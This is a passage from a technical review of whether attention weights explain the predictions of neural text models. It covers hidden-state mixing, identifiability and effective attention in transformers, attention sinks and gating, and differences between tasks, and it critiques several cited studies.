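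They began with the observation that the average attention a token receives falls steeply with distance. In GPT-2, a token 80 positions back gets 92% less attention than one 5 positions back. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they call function tokens, relay information across these distances. If so, more attention to function tokens should help the model. They added a constant δ to the attention scores of all function tokens before the softmax, in every layer and head, and tried values of δ up to 2.

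| Model | Random seeds | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement (at best +0.33 percentage points) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm of up to 5.03 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to +2.82 points at 15 tokens, −1.53 points at 40 tokens, roughly zero overall |

Before interpreting these results, Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had moved. With δ = 2, they report that function tokens 5 positions back received 16% more attention in OPT and 24% more in LLaMA-1B. They conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't control it, and that function tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain.

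The experiment supports this only weakly. A δ of 2 multiplies a function token's weight by about 7.4 relative to other tokens. Within a single set of weights, a rise of only 16 to 24% would mean that function tokens already held roughly four fifths of the attention. The starting value for OPT, 0.0113, also equals the study's average for tokens of every kind at that distance, so the check may not have isolated function tokens. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that they did not verify the shift at longer distances. They also don't define the percentage points for this experiment. Elsewhere in the study, "degradation" can mean a loss of either attention or predictive accuracy, and only a loss of accuracy would be a change in behaviour. The harm to LLaMA-3B is also doubtful, because it is based on two seeds and its largest value came with a δ of only 0.1.

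The contrast was clearer in a further experiment, where inserting commas between neighbouring content words, to imitate clause boundaries, lowered GPT-2's probability for a target word 80 tokens away by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words at random places. Dangal and Shakya's explanation is that a new comma adds a new hidden state, whereas extra attention only goes to hidden states that are already fixed. That would be true of Serrano and Smith's models, where attention comes last. But in a transformer such as GPT-2, changing the attention in one layer changes the hidden states in the next, so Dangal and Shakya's attention intervention changed both and can't separate their effects.

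Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models whose attention falls faster are worse at recalling facts. Each text contained four invented facts, and the model had to rank the right name above three others, which would happen about 25% of the time by chance. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5%. LLaMA-1B's attention falls faster than OPT's, so this result is what attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya describe it as the opposite. The trend within each model is better evidence for their view. Both models recalled more as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, while average attention fell. However, the longer texts also placed the competing facts further apart.

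## Attention falls on hidden states, not on words

Serrano and Smith asked only whether attention ranks the hidden states correctly. A heatmap colours words, so its reader also assumes that each hidden state still represents the word at its position.

### Following "not" through the encoder

An invented recurrent encoder reads the phrase "not a good film" from left to right. At each word it updates a hidden state hₜ made of two numbers. One records whether a negation has occurred, and the other is a running sentiment, nine tenths of which carries over to the next word. The word "good" adds 3 to the running sentiment, or subtracts 3 if a negation came before it. The other words add nothing. The classifier uses only the running sentiment, so that number is the position's score θ · hₜ. The attention weights are invented too.

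| Position | Attention weight | θ · hₜ | θ · hₜ after deleting "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.05 | 0 | |
| a | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 0.30 | −3 | 3 |
| film | 0.60 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The total score is −2.52, which gives a probability of 0.074 that the review is favourable. On the heatmap, "film" is the darkest word and "not" is almost white, but "film" contributed nothing of its own. Its hidden state is negative because the encoder carried the combined effect of "not" and "good" forward to that position.

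Deleting "not" from the text and running the model again raises the probability from 0.074 to 0.93 (if the other weights keep their proportions), so the leave-one-out importance of "not" is about 0.86. Erasing "not" at the attention layer, as Serrano and Smith did, lowers the probability only to 0.066. Both results are right. The small weight shows that the hidden state at "not" hardly matters, and it misleads only when someone reads it as the importance of the word.

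A real BiLSTM has a much larger memory and learns what to keep in it. It also reads the text backwards, so the hidden state at "not" can contain "good film" as well. But it may handle negation less neatly than the invented encoder. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, show a sentence that all their models classify as negative, apparently just because it contains the word "difficult".

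In 2017, before the debate began, Koehn and Knowles reported that recurrent encoders in translation can shift a word's information, so that attention falls one word away from where a reader would expect it. Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent text classifiers do something similar, spreading the information from a few informative words over many positions.

### Why mixing makes the weights matter less

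If the encoder spreads the same evidence over the whole text, it makes little difference which positions get the attention. Suppose every hidden state lies within a distance r of one shared vector h̄, so that hₜ = h̄ + dₜ and no dₜ is longer than r. Because the weights sum to 1, the average is

c = h̄ + Σₜ aₜdₜ

and it also lies within r of h̄, whatever the weights are. Now compare two sets of weights, a and a′, and let D = ½ Σₜ |aₜ − a′ₜ| be the share of the weight that has moved. The two averages differ by Σₜ (aₜ − a′ₜ)dₜ, which can't be longer than 2rD, so the scores satisfy

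|θ · c − θ · c′| ≤ 2r‖θ‖D

The logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so the probability changes by at most r‖θ‖D/2. If r‖θ‖ is 0.1, moving all the attention changes the probability by at most 0.05.

The hidden states don't even have to be close to each other in every respect. The classifier responds only to their component along θ, which gives a tighter bound:

|θ · c − θ · c′| ≤ D (maxₜ θ · hₜ − minₜ θ · hₜ)

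In the example, "good" has a score of −3 and "film" has a score of −2.7. A model would output 0.047 with all its attention on "good" and 0.063 with all of it on "film".

Tutek and Šnajder measured how similar the scores are in trained BiLSTMs. They gave each hidden state to the classifier by itself, as if it had received all the attention. In a sentence from SST, most words on their own produced nearly the same probability as the full model. The table shows the average probability from a single hidden state, for texts that the model classified correctly. With two classes, 0.5 means that the average hidden state favours neither. The other columns show how many F1 points the same trained model lost when the experimenters replaced its weights. (Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform test was different, because they trained a new model with uniform weights.)

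| Dataset | Average probability from one hidden state | Loss with uniform weights | Loss with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.887 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.811 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| SST | 0.712 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| IMDB | 0.625 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| Anemia | 0.568 | 21.6 | 22.4 |

If mixing makes the weights unimportant, the losses should be small where a typical hidden state already gives the answer. AG News and Anemia fit this prediction well, but 20 Newsgroups doesn't, perhaps because an average can hide a few positions whose scores are far from the rest.

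The IMDB figure shows that the typical hidden state in a film review is fairly close to neutral, so mixing can't be the only reason Jain and Wallace found adversarial weights so easily there. Review length must also play a part, because a long review has many positions and therefore many ways to reach the same score.

Tutek and Šnajder also tried encoders with more recurrent layers, which can mix more information from other words into each hidden state. With one, two and three layers, shuffling the attention weights lowered performance by 13.4, 3.8 and 1.4 points on IMDB, and by 5.0, 1.2 and 0.7 points on SST. They call these results far from conclusive. A model with almost uniform weights would also lose very little from shuffling, and some of their models with dot-product attention had learned such weights. Their main proposal was to train the encoder so that each hidden state stays closer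 to its own word.

### Encoders that mix less

If mixing causes the problem, attention should do better in models that mix less. Jain and Wallace tested this with an encoder that transforms each word vector separately, so the hidden state at "film" depends only on "film". The table compares Kendall's tau between attention and gradient importance for the two encoders.

| Dataset | BiLSTM | No mixing |
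|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Anemia | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.81 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| SNLI | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

On SST, the share of word pairs that attention and gradients order the same way rises from about 70% to about 85%. Attention's correlation with leave-one-out importance also rises, by about 0.375 on average. The models without mixing classified texts about as well as the BiLSTMs but answered questions markedly worse, so the CNN row compares a good model with a poor one.

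Jain and Wallace concluded that the problem probably lies in computing attention from mixed hidden states and then displaying it on the original words. The formulas support them, but they also show that part of the improvement is automatic. Without mixing, and leaving aside constant terms, the gradient importance of a word is

gₜ = ŷ(1 − ŷ) aₜ |θ · hₜ|

The factor ŷ(1 − ŷ) is the same for every word, so the gradient ranks words by the attention weight times the size of the position's score. As with Lopardo and colleagues' formulas, some correlation follows from the shared factor aₜ alone. In a BiLSTM the corresponding formula is

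gₜ = ŷ(1 − ŷ) |Σₛ aₛ θ · (Jₛₜxₜ)|

where Jₛₜ describes how the hidden state at position s responds to the word at position t. The weight at "film" now multiplies part of the effect of "not", and the weight at "not" is only one term among many.

Leave-one-out importance has this overlap too. Without mixing, deleting a word has the same effect as erasing its position, and the size of that effect also depends on aₜ. The comparison is therefore good evidence that mixing separates the weights from the words, but much weaker evidence that training puts the weight on the right words when there is no mixing.

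Serrano and Smith compared models with a recurrent encoder that covers the whole text, a convolutional encoder in which each position receives information from at most two neighbours on either side, and no encoder. In the models that attend to words, decisions flipped after far fewer removals with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and after the fewest with no encoder. On Amazon reviews with no encoder, for instance, fewer than 3% of texts needed more than half their words removed to flip the decision under three of the four removal orders. With a recurrent encoder, the median text sometimes needed nearly all of its words removed.

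The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was much smaller in the hierarchical models, which attend to sentences. Serrano and Smith point out that these texts have few sentences, so a window of two neighbours on either side covers much of the text.

Without an encoder, random removal also usually flipped decisions sooner, which suggests that those decisions were more fragile in general, so early flips alone don't show that attention works better. The word-level models without an encoder were also 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones. The comparison with other removal orders does count in favour of attention. Without an encoder, ordering by attention flipped decisions about as quickly as ordering by gradient, or more quickly, whereas with an encoder it was clearly slower. Ordering by gradient times attention was still often the fastest.

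### How much of its own word a transformer keeps

Every self-attention layer in a transformer adds information from other positions to each hidden state. Only the first layer averages values computed from single words, so a heatmap of its weights correctly shows attention to individual words. From the second layer on, attention falls on hidden states that earlier layers have mixed.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) first tested whether hidden states in BERT-base can still be matched to their tokens, using 408 short texts averaging 58 tokens. For each layer, they trained a linear map from hidden states back to the model's input vectors, then picked the input vector in the same text that was closest to the result. This identified the right token 93% of the time even after the last of the 12 layers. Without a trained map, picking the input vector closest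 to the hidden state itself worked well up to layer 4 and then steadily less well.

The test is fairly lenient. The map only has to pick out the right token from the few dozen in one text, and it could partly rely on the token's position instead of the word, since the input vectors encode both. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, because other researchers had found that BERT discards much of the positional information after layer 3.

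Their second test measured how much each input token contributes to a hidden state. They computed how strongly the hidden state responds to a small change in each input vector, then divided each result by the total over all inputs.

| After layer | Median contribution of the position's own token | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
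| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

In a text of 58 tokens, an equal share would be 1.7%, so a token still contributes about six times that to its own final hidden state. But almost nine tenths of the total comes from the other tokens. These percentages measure sensitivity to small changes, so they are only a rough guide to how much information about each word the hidden state contains.

The two tests are compatible, because a hidden state can preserve the identity of "film" and also hold a lot of information about "not" and "good". After the last layer, at least 23% of tokens must be identifiable even though another token contributes more to their hidden state than they do. Identifiability is not enough to justify reading a heatmap as attention to words, because a later layer that attends to the position of "film" may use only the information that came from the other words.

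Brunner and colleagues found that most of the mixing is local. The closest neighbours contributed the most in every layer they compared, although distant words gained influence in the later layers. A heatmap of a middle layer may therefore often highlight roughly the right phrase, even if it misses the right word. This doesn't apply to the marker that BERT places at the start of every text, whose final hidden state the classifier uses, because the marker doesn't stand for a word and its hidden state collects information from far away.

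The mixing also affects methods that add up the attention a position receives across layers, because the position holds a different mixture of words in each layer.

### Where a head reads and what it passes on

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe an attention head as a device that moves information from one position to another. The head's output at position i is

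Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector at position j. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which depend on the query and key matrices, fix where the head reads. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, fix what it passes on. A heatmap displays only A.

An attention head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions of a vector that may have thousands. Elhage and colleagues think models often reserve some of the vector's dimensions for information about other tokens. A head with a large weight on "film" could therefore copy only the information that a negation came earlier, and nothing about films.

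In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied why a head attends where it does. They split the hidden states into "features", components that often have a recognisable meaning. An attention score before the softmax is a product of a query and a key, so splitting the hidden states turns the score into a sum of terms. Most of these terms pair one feature at the reading position with one at the position being read.

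They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". A heatmap would show attention going from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally". The decomposition shows that the heads attend to "Sally" partly because of the first "Aunt". Earlier heads had copied information about that word to the "Sally" position, and the hidden state there contains a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed this feature from the keys of the 3 to 10% of heads most involved, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

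This method explains individual scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, because the softmax normalizes the scores together. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the features that keep a head from attending elsewhere. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides attention scores among features, and it measures how much of each score the identified features leave unexplained.

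## Different attention weights, same output: identifiability in transformers

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative weights for each text, and the weights they found kept the prediction only roughly the same. Brunner and colleagues proved that, for a transformer's attention head, alternative weights always exist once the text is long enough, and that these leave the head's output exactly unchanged. Every later layer therefore receives the same input. Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely.

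### The null space of a head

For a text of n tokens, the output of a head is the matrix product AT. Each row of A contains the weights with which one position averages over all the others. Row j of T is the vector that the head passes on from position j, written W_O W_V xⱼ in the previous section. (T stood for the length of a text in earlier sections. Here it is a matrix, and the length is n.)

Take one row a of A and add some vector z to it. The new output is

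(a + z)T = aT + zT

which equals the old output if zT = 0. The vectors z with this property form the left null space of T. Its dimension is n − rank(T), where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. In BERT-base, value vectors have 64 entries. The matrix W_O turns them into vectors with 768 entries, but it can't raise their rank above 64, so the null space has at least n − 64 dimensions. With 64 tokens or fewer it may contain only the zero vector, in which case the weights are identifiable. With 512 tokens it has at least 448 dimensions.

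The new weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of z must sum to 0. This adds one linear equation, which removes at most one dimension. The new weights also must not be negative. Softmax weights are always positive, so adding a small enough multiple of z never makes them negative. If nearly all the attention is on one token, the other weights are close to 0, and the multiple may have to be very small. The proof therefore guarantees that alternative weights exist for every text of more than 65 tokens, but not that they look much different on a heatmap.

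A head with four positions and vectors of two entries shows how different they can be.

| Position | Vector passed on | Weights A | Weights B | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both sets of weights give the output (0.5, 0.5), although positions 1 and 2 have the highest weights under A and the lowest under B. Subtracting A from B gives z = (−0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3). Position 3 passes on the sum of what positions 1 and 2 pass on, so taking 0.3 from each of them and adding 0.3 to position 3 leaves the output unchanged. The remaining 0.3 goes to position 4, which passes on nothing. All weights of the form (0.4 − u, 0.4 − u, 0.1 + u, 0.1 + u) give the same output. They range from (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), where only positions 1 and 2 are attended to, to (0, 0, 0.5,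 0.5), where only positions 3 and 4 are.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They split each row a into a component in the null space and a component at right angles to it, and called the second component effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, spell out the calculation. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, yields perpendicular vectors u₁, …, uₖ of length 1 that span the null space, and effective attention is

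a⊥ = a − Σⱼ (a · uⱼ) uⱼ

In the example, u₁ = (1, 1, −1, 0)/√3 and u₂ = (0, 0, 0, 1). For weights A, the formula subtracts 0.7/3 times (1, 1, −1, 0) and 0.1 times (0, 0, 0, 1), which leaves (1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 0). Weights B give the same result. Effective attention sums to 2/3 here, so it is not a distribution, and in other cases some entries are negative. Brunner and colleagues accept this and suggest that the signs may contain useful information.

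Effective attention is unique because it depends on the original weights only through the output. Of all the sets of coefficients that would produce that output, it has the smallest sum of squares. It therefore does not show how the head put the output together. If two positions pass on identical vectors, effective attention gives both the same value, even if the head puts a weight of 0.8 on one and almost none on the other. In the table, position 3 has the most effective attention even under weights A, where the head gave it only a tenth of its attention.

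### What changed in BERT

Brunner and colleagues compared the two kinds of attention in BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two kinds were identical for passages of up to 64 tokens, as the theory requires, but for longer passages their correlation fell as length increased.

Attention to the separator, a token that BERT places at the end of each input segment, changed most visibly. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues had found that the separator attracts much of the attention in the middle layers, and that periods and commas do so in the last layers. They had also concluded from gradients that attending to the separator generally does nothing. When Brunner and colleagues averaged effective attention, the peak at the separator disappeared, as did the sharp peak at punctuation in layers 10 to 12. In one passage they examined closely, removing the null-space component also revealed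 a link between the verb "make" and a pronoun 48 positions away, though they warn against drawing conclusions from one example.

Sun and Marasović tested this more systematically on five language tasks. They used an image classifier to sort BERT's grids of weights into types. A vertical stripe in a grid means that many positions attend to the same token, typically a separator. A block means that positions attend to one of the two sentences in the input.

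| Task | Grids with vertical stripes: ordinary | Effective | Grids with blocks: ordinary | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 43.1% | 14.3% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 46.7% | 16.6% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 43.1% | 8.5% | 4.7% | 29.3% |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 37.3% | 14.2% | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of single sentences) | 17.6% | 15.4% | 38.5% | 33.8% |

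They also examined the last layer's attention at the start marker, which BERT uses to classify the text. Under ordinary attention, the separator was one of the two most attended kinds of token on every task except QNLI. Under effective attention, it was in the top two only on SST-2, and weight appeared to shift to nouns, verbs and pronouns. Attention to the start marker remained, although it had vanished in Brunner and colleagues' example. Sun and Marasović conclude that researchers should use effective attention to study transformers, because it is the part of attention that contributes to the output.

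The results on short texts give some reason to doubt these figures. Sentences in SST average 19 words, and at that length effective attention should equal ordinary attention exactly. Yet the results for SST-2 differ. Diagonal patterns, for instance, rise from 6.1% to 11.5%. Sun and Marasović state the condition for a null space in terms of the maximum input length, which they set to 128. If they padded shorter texts and included the padding tokens in the calculation, effective attention would move some weight onto those tokens, and part of the change would be an artefact.

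Effective attention, even when calculated correctly, can be high for a position that contributes almost nothing to the output. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.1 and 0.9 on two positions whose vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 0.001). The second vector is tiny but not exactly zero, and the weights are identifiable, so the second position's effective attention is still 0.9. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector avoids this problem. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues did this in 2020 and, as Sun and Marasović note, found that the separator, punctuation and the start marker all made small contributions.

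### Whether the head could have produced the other weights

The proof lets the weights vary freely, but a head computes them from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that Brunner and colleagues ignored this step. The scores before the softmax form the matrix QKᵀ/√64, where Q and K contain the queries and keys of all positions. Because each key has 64 entries, this matrix has rank at most 64. A head can therefore produce an alternative set of weights only if some score matrix of rank 64 or less yields them.

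To test this, they trained a one-layer transformer on IMDB film reviews and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 alternative grids of weights from random combinations of null-space vectors, then converted the grids back into scores. Every grid required scores with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of these grids.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a randomly built matrix almost never has a low rank. The test shows that most alternatives are out of reach, not that all of them are, and Bhardwaj and colleagues themselves conclude that the weights may still not be unique. Counting unknowns suggests that they are not. The queries and keys of a text contain 64n numbers each. Of these, 64 × 65 are redundant, since some changes to the queries and keys leave all the weights the same. Keeping the output fixed imposes 64n conditions,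 which leaves

64n + 64n − 64 × 65 − 64n = 64(n − 65)

free directions. Without the restriction to queries and keys, there are n(n − 65). For a review of 128 tokens the restriction removes half of the freedom, and for 512 tokens seven eighths, but in general some alternatives should remain for any text of more than 65 tokens.

However, neither Brunner and colleagues' proof nor this count addresses Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that a real model has to use the same parameters to produce its attention weights for every text.

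Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest two changes that make the weights more identifiable. One is to use smaller keys, which the same count supports, because keys of 32 entries or fewer give at least as many conditions as unknowns. The other is to give each head value vectors of 512 entries and add the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. In their trained model, this removed the null space for reviews of up to about 380 tokens.

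Neither change lowered accuracy across ten classification datasets. On IMDB, the ordinary design classified 80.3% of reviews correctly with keys of 64 entries and 88.4% with keys of a single entry. With a single entry, every score is the product of two numbers, so each position ranks all the tokens in the same order or in reverse. If attention this crude works better than the standard kind, the task can't need sophisticated attention. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that more complex tasks could need larger keys.

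### A projection that sums to 1

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, want to keep attention as an explanation and see non-identifiability as the obstacle. They argue that a faithful explanation must support a statement of the form "had the attention been different, the prediction would have been different", which is false if very different weights give the same prediction. They also consider effective attention an unsuitable replacement, because a mixture with negative weights is hard to interpret.

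Their solution, efficient attention, adds a column of ones to T before computing the null space. The projection then removes only vectors whose entries sum to 0, so the result still sums to 1 and gives the same output. In the four-position example, both A and B become (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). That is a distribution, but it assigns a quarter of the attention to position 4, which contributes nothing to the output. Brunner and colleagues had considered versions like this one and pointed out that they would put components that don't affect the output back into the weights.

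Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but there is a small counterexample. If three positions have the values −1, 0 and 1 and the attention weights 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96, their efficient attention weights are about −0.14, 0.33 and 0.80. These sum to 1 (apart from rounding) and give the same output, 0.94, but one is negative. The proof goes from n weights to n + 1 by expressing the last weight in terms of the others, but the remaining weights may not satisfy the conditions the argument requires.

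Their experiments use the recurrent and similar classifiers from the 2019 debate, not transformers. Replacing the original weights with efficient attention changed the predictions by 0.02 to 0.03 (root mean square). They attribute this to approximation errors, although the change should be zero algebraically and rounding errors would be much smaller. To show that different efficient attention leads to different predictions, they replaced each weight a with 1 − a. They don't mention rescaling the new weights, which sum to n − 1 instead of 1, so it isn't surprising that the predictions changed.

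A head's output uniquely determines its efficient attention, but the model's prediction doesn't, because later layers can turn different head outputs into the same prediction.

### Whether an explanation needs identifiable weights

The term "identifiability" comes from statistics, where researchers have to infer parameters from data alone. They don't have to infer attention weights, because the program that runs the model can print the ones it used.

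Two sets of weights can also produce the same output without being equivalent. If we erase position 1 in the example, as Serrano and Smith did in their classifiers, and rescale the remaining weights, the output changes from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.17, 0.83) under weights A, but only to (0.44, 0.56) under weights B. The head depends much more on position 1 under A, as the weights indicate. Effective attention is the same in both cases, so it can't show this difference.

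The null space shows, as adversarial attention does for BiLSTMs, that different weights would not necessarily have led to a different result. But identifiability is neither necessary nor sufficient for weights to be informative. In a text of 40 tokens, for example, a head's weights can be fully identifiable even if most of the attention is on a separator token that contributes almost nothing to the head's output.

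### Why attention sinks arise

Large language models have the same problem on a larger scale. An attention sink is a position, often the first token, that receives much attention but contributes little content. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured how much attention goes to the first token in an ordinary model. It was 46.7% on average across layers, and 83% in one of them. A reader who took these weights at face value would conclude that the opening word of nearly every text is by far the most important one. (Vision transformers have comparable artefacts.)

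The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1. For example, a head may attend to earlier mentions of a name. The text often contains none, but the head must still distribute all of its attention. If the head puts that attention on a position that passes on very little, it adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the first token comes to serve this purpose in Llama and Qwen models. These models read from left to right, so the first token can attend only to itself, and later tokens don't affect how the attention layers process it. An early layer then raises a few entries of the first token's hidden state to extreme values, sometimes in the thousands. The model rescales every hidden state to a standard length before each attention layer, which shrinks the first token's other entries to almost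 nothing. The result is nearly the same vector whichever word comes first. In each of the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary developed such extreme values when placed at the start. The first position therefore has a nearly constant key, and many heads learn queries that match it by default.

Extreme values are only one way to produce attention sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters with a different form of rescaling, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 153, while their measure of how common sinks are rose from 46% to 61%. Head size mattered more, with the measure rising from 4% for heads of 8 dimensions to 46% for heads of 128, presumably because larger heads have more room to separate the sink's key from the others.

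Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found another way that sinks form. In GPT-2-style models, the sink results from a constant added to the queries, the first layer's processing of position information, and the structure of the key matrix. Models that lack any one of these components still develop sinks, so different architectures probably develop them in different ways. This fits the idea that sinks meet a need created by softmax attention.

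### Removing sinks with gates

If heads use sinks to contribute nothing, they should stop doing so once they have another way to switch themselves off. Qiu and colleagues tested this by adding a gate after the averaging step. With Y as the output of a head and X as the hidden states at the positions doing the reading, the gated output is

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where W is a learned matrix, σ is again the logistic function, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention is. They trained several versions of a model with 15 billion parameters.

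| Gate | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate value for each entry of each head's output | 4.8% |
| One value per head | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Applied to the value vectors before averaging | 29.7% |
| Independent of the input | 36.4% |
| Restricted to values between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% |

The sink nearly disappears only if each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the query, and it can close almost completely. A gate that never falls below 0.5 can't switch a head off and leaves the sink almost as strong as before. When Sun and colleagues repeated part of this experiment with their own models, gates that responded to the current hidden state removed the sinks, but gates that depended only on the position or the original token did not.

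*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) interprets these results the same way, attributing sinks to the fixed total of attention that each head must distribute. It cites related work in which replacing softmax with a function that can return zero also removes the sink. It cautions that the evidence for gating comes from models with ordinary softmax attention, at most 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and that newer models differ in both architecture and context length.

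The weight on a sink shows how far a head is switched off. Suppose a head without a gate puts 0.90 of its attention on a sink that contributes nothing to the output, 0.08 on "waste" and 0.02 on "time". A gated head with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the two words and a gate of 0.1 has exactly the same output. Its heatmap looks much cleaner and shows "waste" as nearly black, but the word contributes no more than it does in the first head. The average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' best model was 0.116, so a heatmap of such a model can greatly overstate what a head contributes unless it also shows the gate.

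## How the task and the type of model change the result

The gates that Qiu and colleagues added to transformers turn each head's output up or down. Shikhar Vashishth and colleagues argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) that attention in an ordinary text classifier is little more than a gate. In their view, this is why Jain and Wallace could change the weights with little effect on the predictions. They argued that tasks that relate one text to another should give different results.

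### When attention is only a gate

A model that classifies single texts has no question to compare the hidden states with. Its query is fixed after training, so the score of a position depends only on the hidden state there. If u(hₜ) stands for that score, the classifier receives

θ · c = (1/Z) Σₜ exp(u(hₜ)) (θ · hₜ),  with Z = Σₛ exp(u(hₛ))

Apart from the shared factor 1/Z, the model multiplies each hidden state by a number computed from that state alone, as a gate would. Because 1/Z is positive, in a two-class model without a constant term it affects the confidence but not the decision. An encoder that produced the vectors exp(u(hₜ))hₜ directly would reach the same decisions with a plain average. This helps explain why Wiegreffe and Pinter's models often lost so little with uniform weights.

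Question answering is different because the query comes from the question. If the encoder processes the passage without the question and the classifier sees only the average c, the question can affect the answer only through the attention weights. Suppose the passage reads "John is in the kitchen. Sandra is in the garden". With uniform weights, c is the same whether the question is about John or Sandra, so the classifier gives the same answer to both questions and gets at least one wrong.

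Vashishth and colleagues tested this on text classification, inference between sentences, question answering and translation, mainly with recurrent encoders. They replaced the learned attention weights with uniform, random or permuted ones. Performance changed little on single texts but fell markedly on text pairs and in translation. *Is Attention Explanation? An Introduction to the Debate* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) adds that the gate argument doesn't extend to self-attention, where every position supplies its own query.

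The division between single texts and text pairs has exceptions. The diabetes notes are single texts, yet their predictions depended heavily on the attention weights. Conversely, Bibal and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Mohankumar and colleagues in which shuffling the attention weights of LSTMs (the usual kind of recurrent encoder) changed the outputs little on question answering, paraphrases and inference, as well as on sentiment. Shuffling can have little effect even when the query varies if the encoder has spread the answer over many positions.

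Even if a model needs its attention weights, they may not explain its predictions. James Thorne and colleagues found in 2019 that LIME gave good explanations of a model for inference between sentences but the model's attention could not, even though this is a task on text pairs.

### What a classifier's attention scores learn about words

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, asked which words training teaches a classifier to attend to. Their main model has no encoder, so every word w keeps the same vector xᵥᵥ wherever it occurs. It therefore has one attention score and one "polarity" for the whole dataset:

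score = xᵥᵥ · q / λ  and  polarity sᵥᵥ = θ · xᵥᵥ

where λ is the scaling factor, usually √m. The score of a text is the average s of its words' polarities, weighted by attention.

Raising a word's attention score draws weight from the other words and changes the text's score at the rate aᵥᵥ(sᵥᵥ − s). Training raises the attention score if doing so moves the text's score towards the correct label. Suppose "waste" has a polarity of −5 in an unfavourable review whose average is −2. More weight on "waste" makes the review's score more negative, which matches its label, so training raises the word's attention score. The same happens to "wonderful" in favourable reviews. A neutral word such as "film" pulls the average towards zero in both kinds of review. Sun and Lu treat the effect on neutral words as negligible, but by their formula training lowers these words' attention scores in any text that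 the model already classifies correctly, which should further widen the gap between neutral and polar words.

Training can disrupt this pattern because it also moves the word vectors along θ to give them the right polarity. If θ and q are not perpendicular, this movement also changes the attention scores, pushing those of positive and negative words in opposite directions. This side effect grows with λ relative to the useful effect. With λ = 10, which equals √m for the vectors used, both positive and negative words mostly had higher attention scores than neutral words after training. With λ = 100 on SST, positive words scored lower than neutral ones.

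Accuracy on SST fell only slightly, from 82.2% with λ = 10 to 81.2% with λ = 100. With the larger λ, the attention scores were so close together that the model almost took a plain average, but the polarities had become larger and determined the prediction instead. A heatmap with its colours stretched to fit the narrow range would suggest that praise had little effect on the prediction, although it still counted fully through its polarity.

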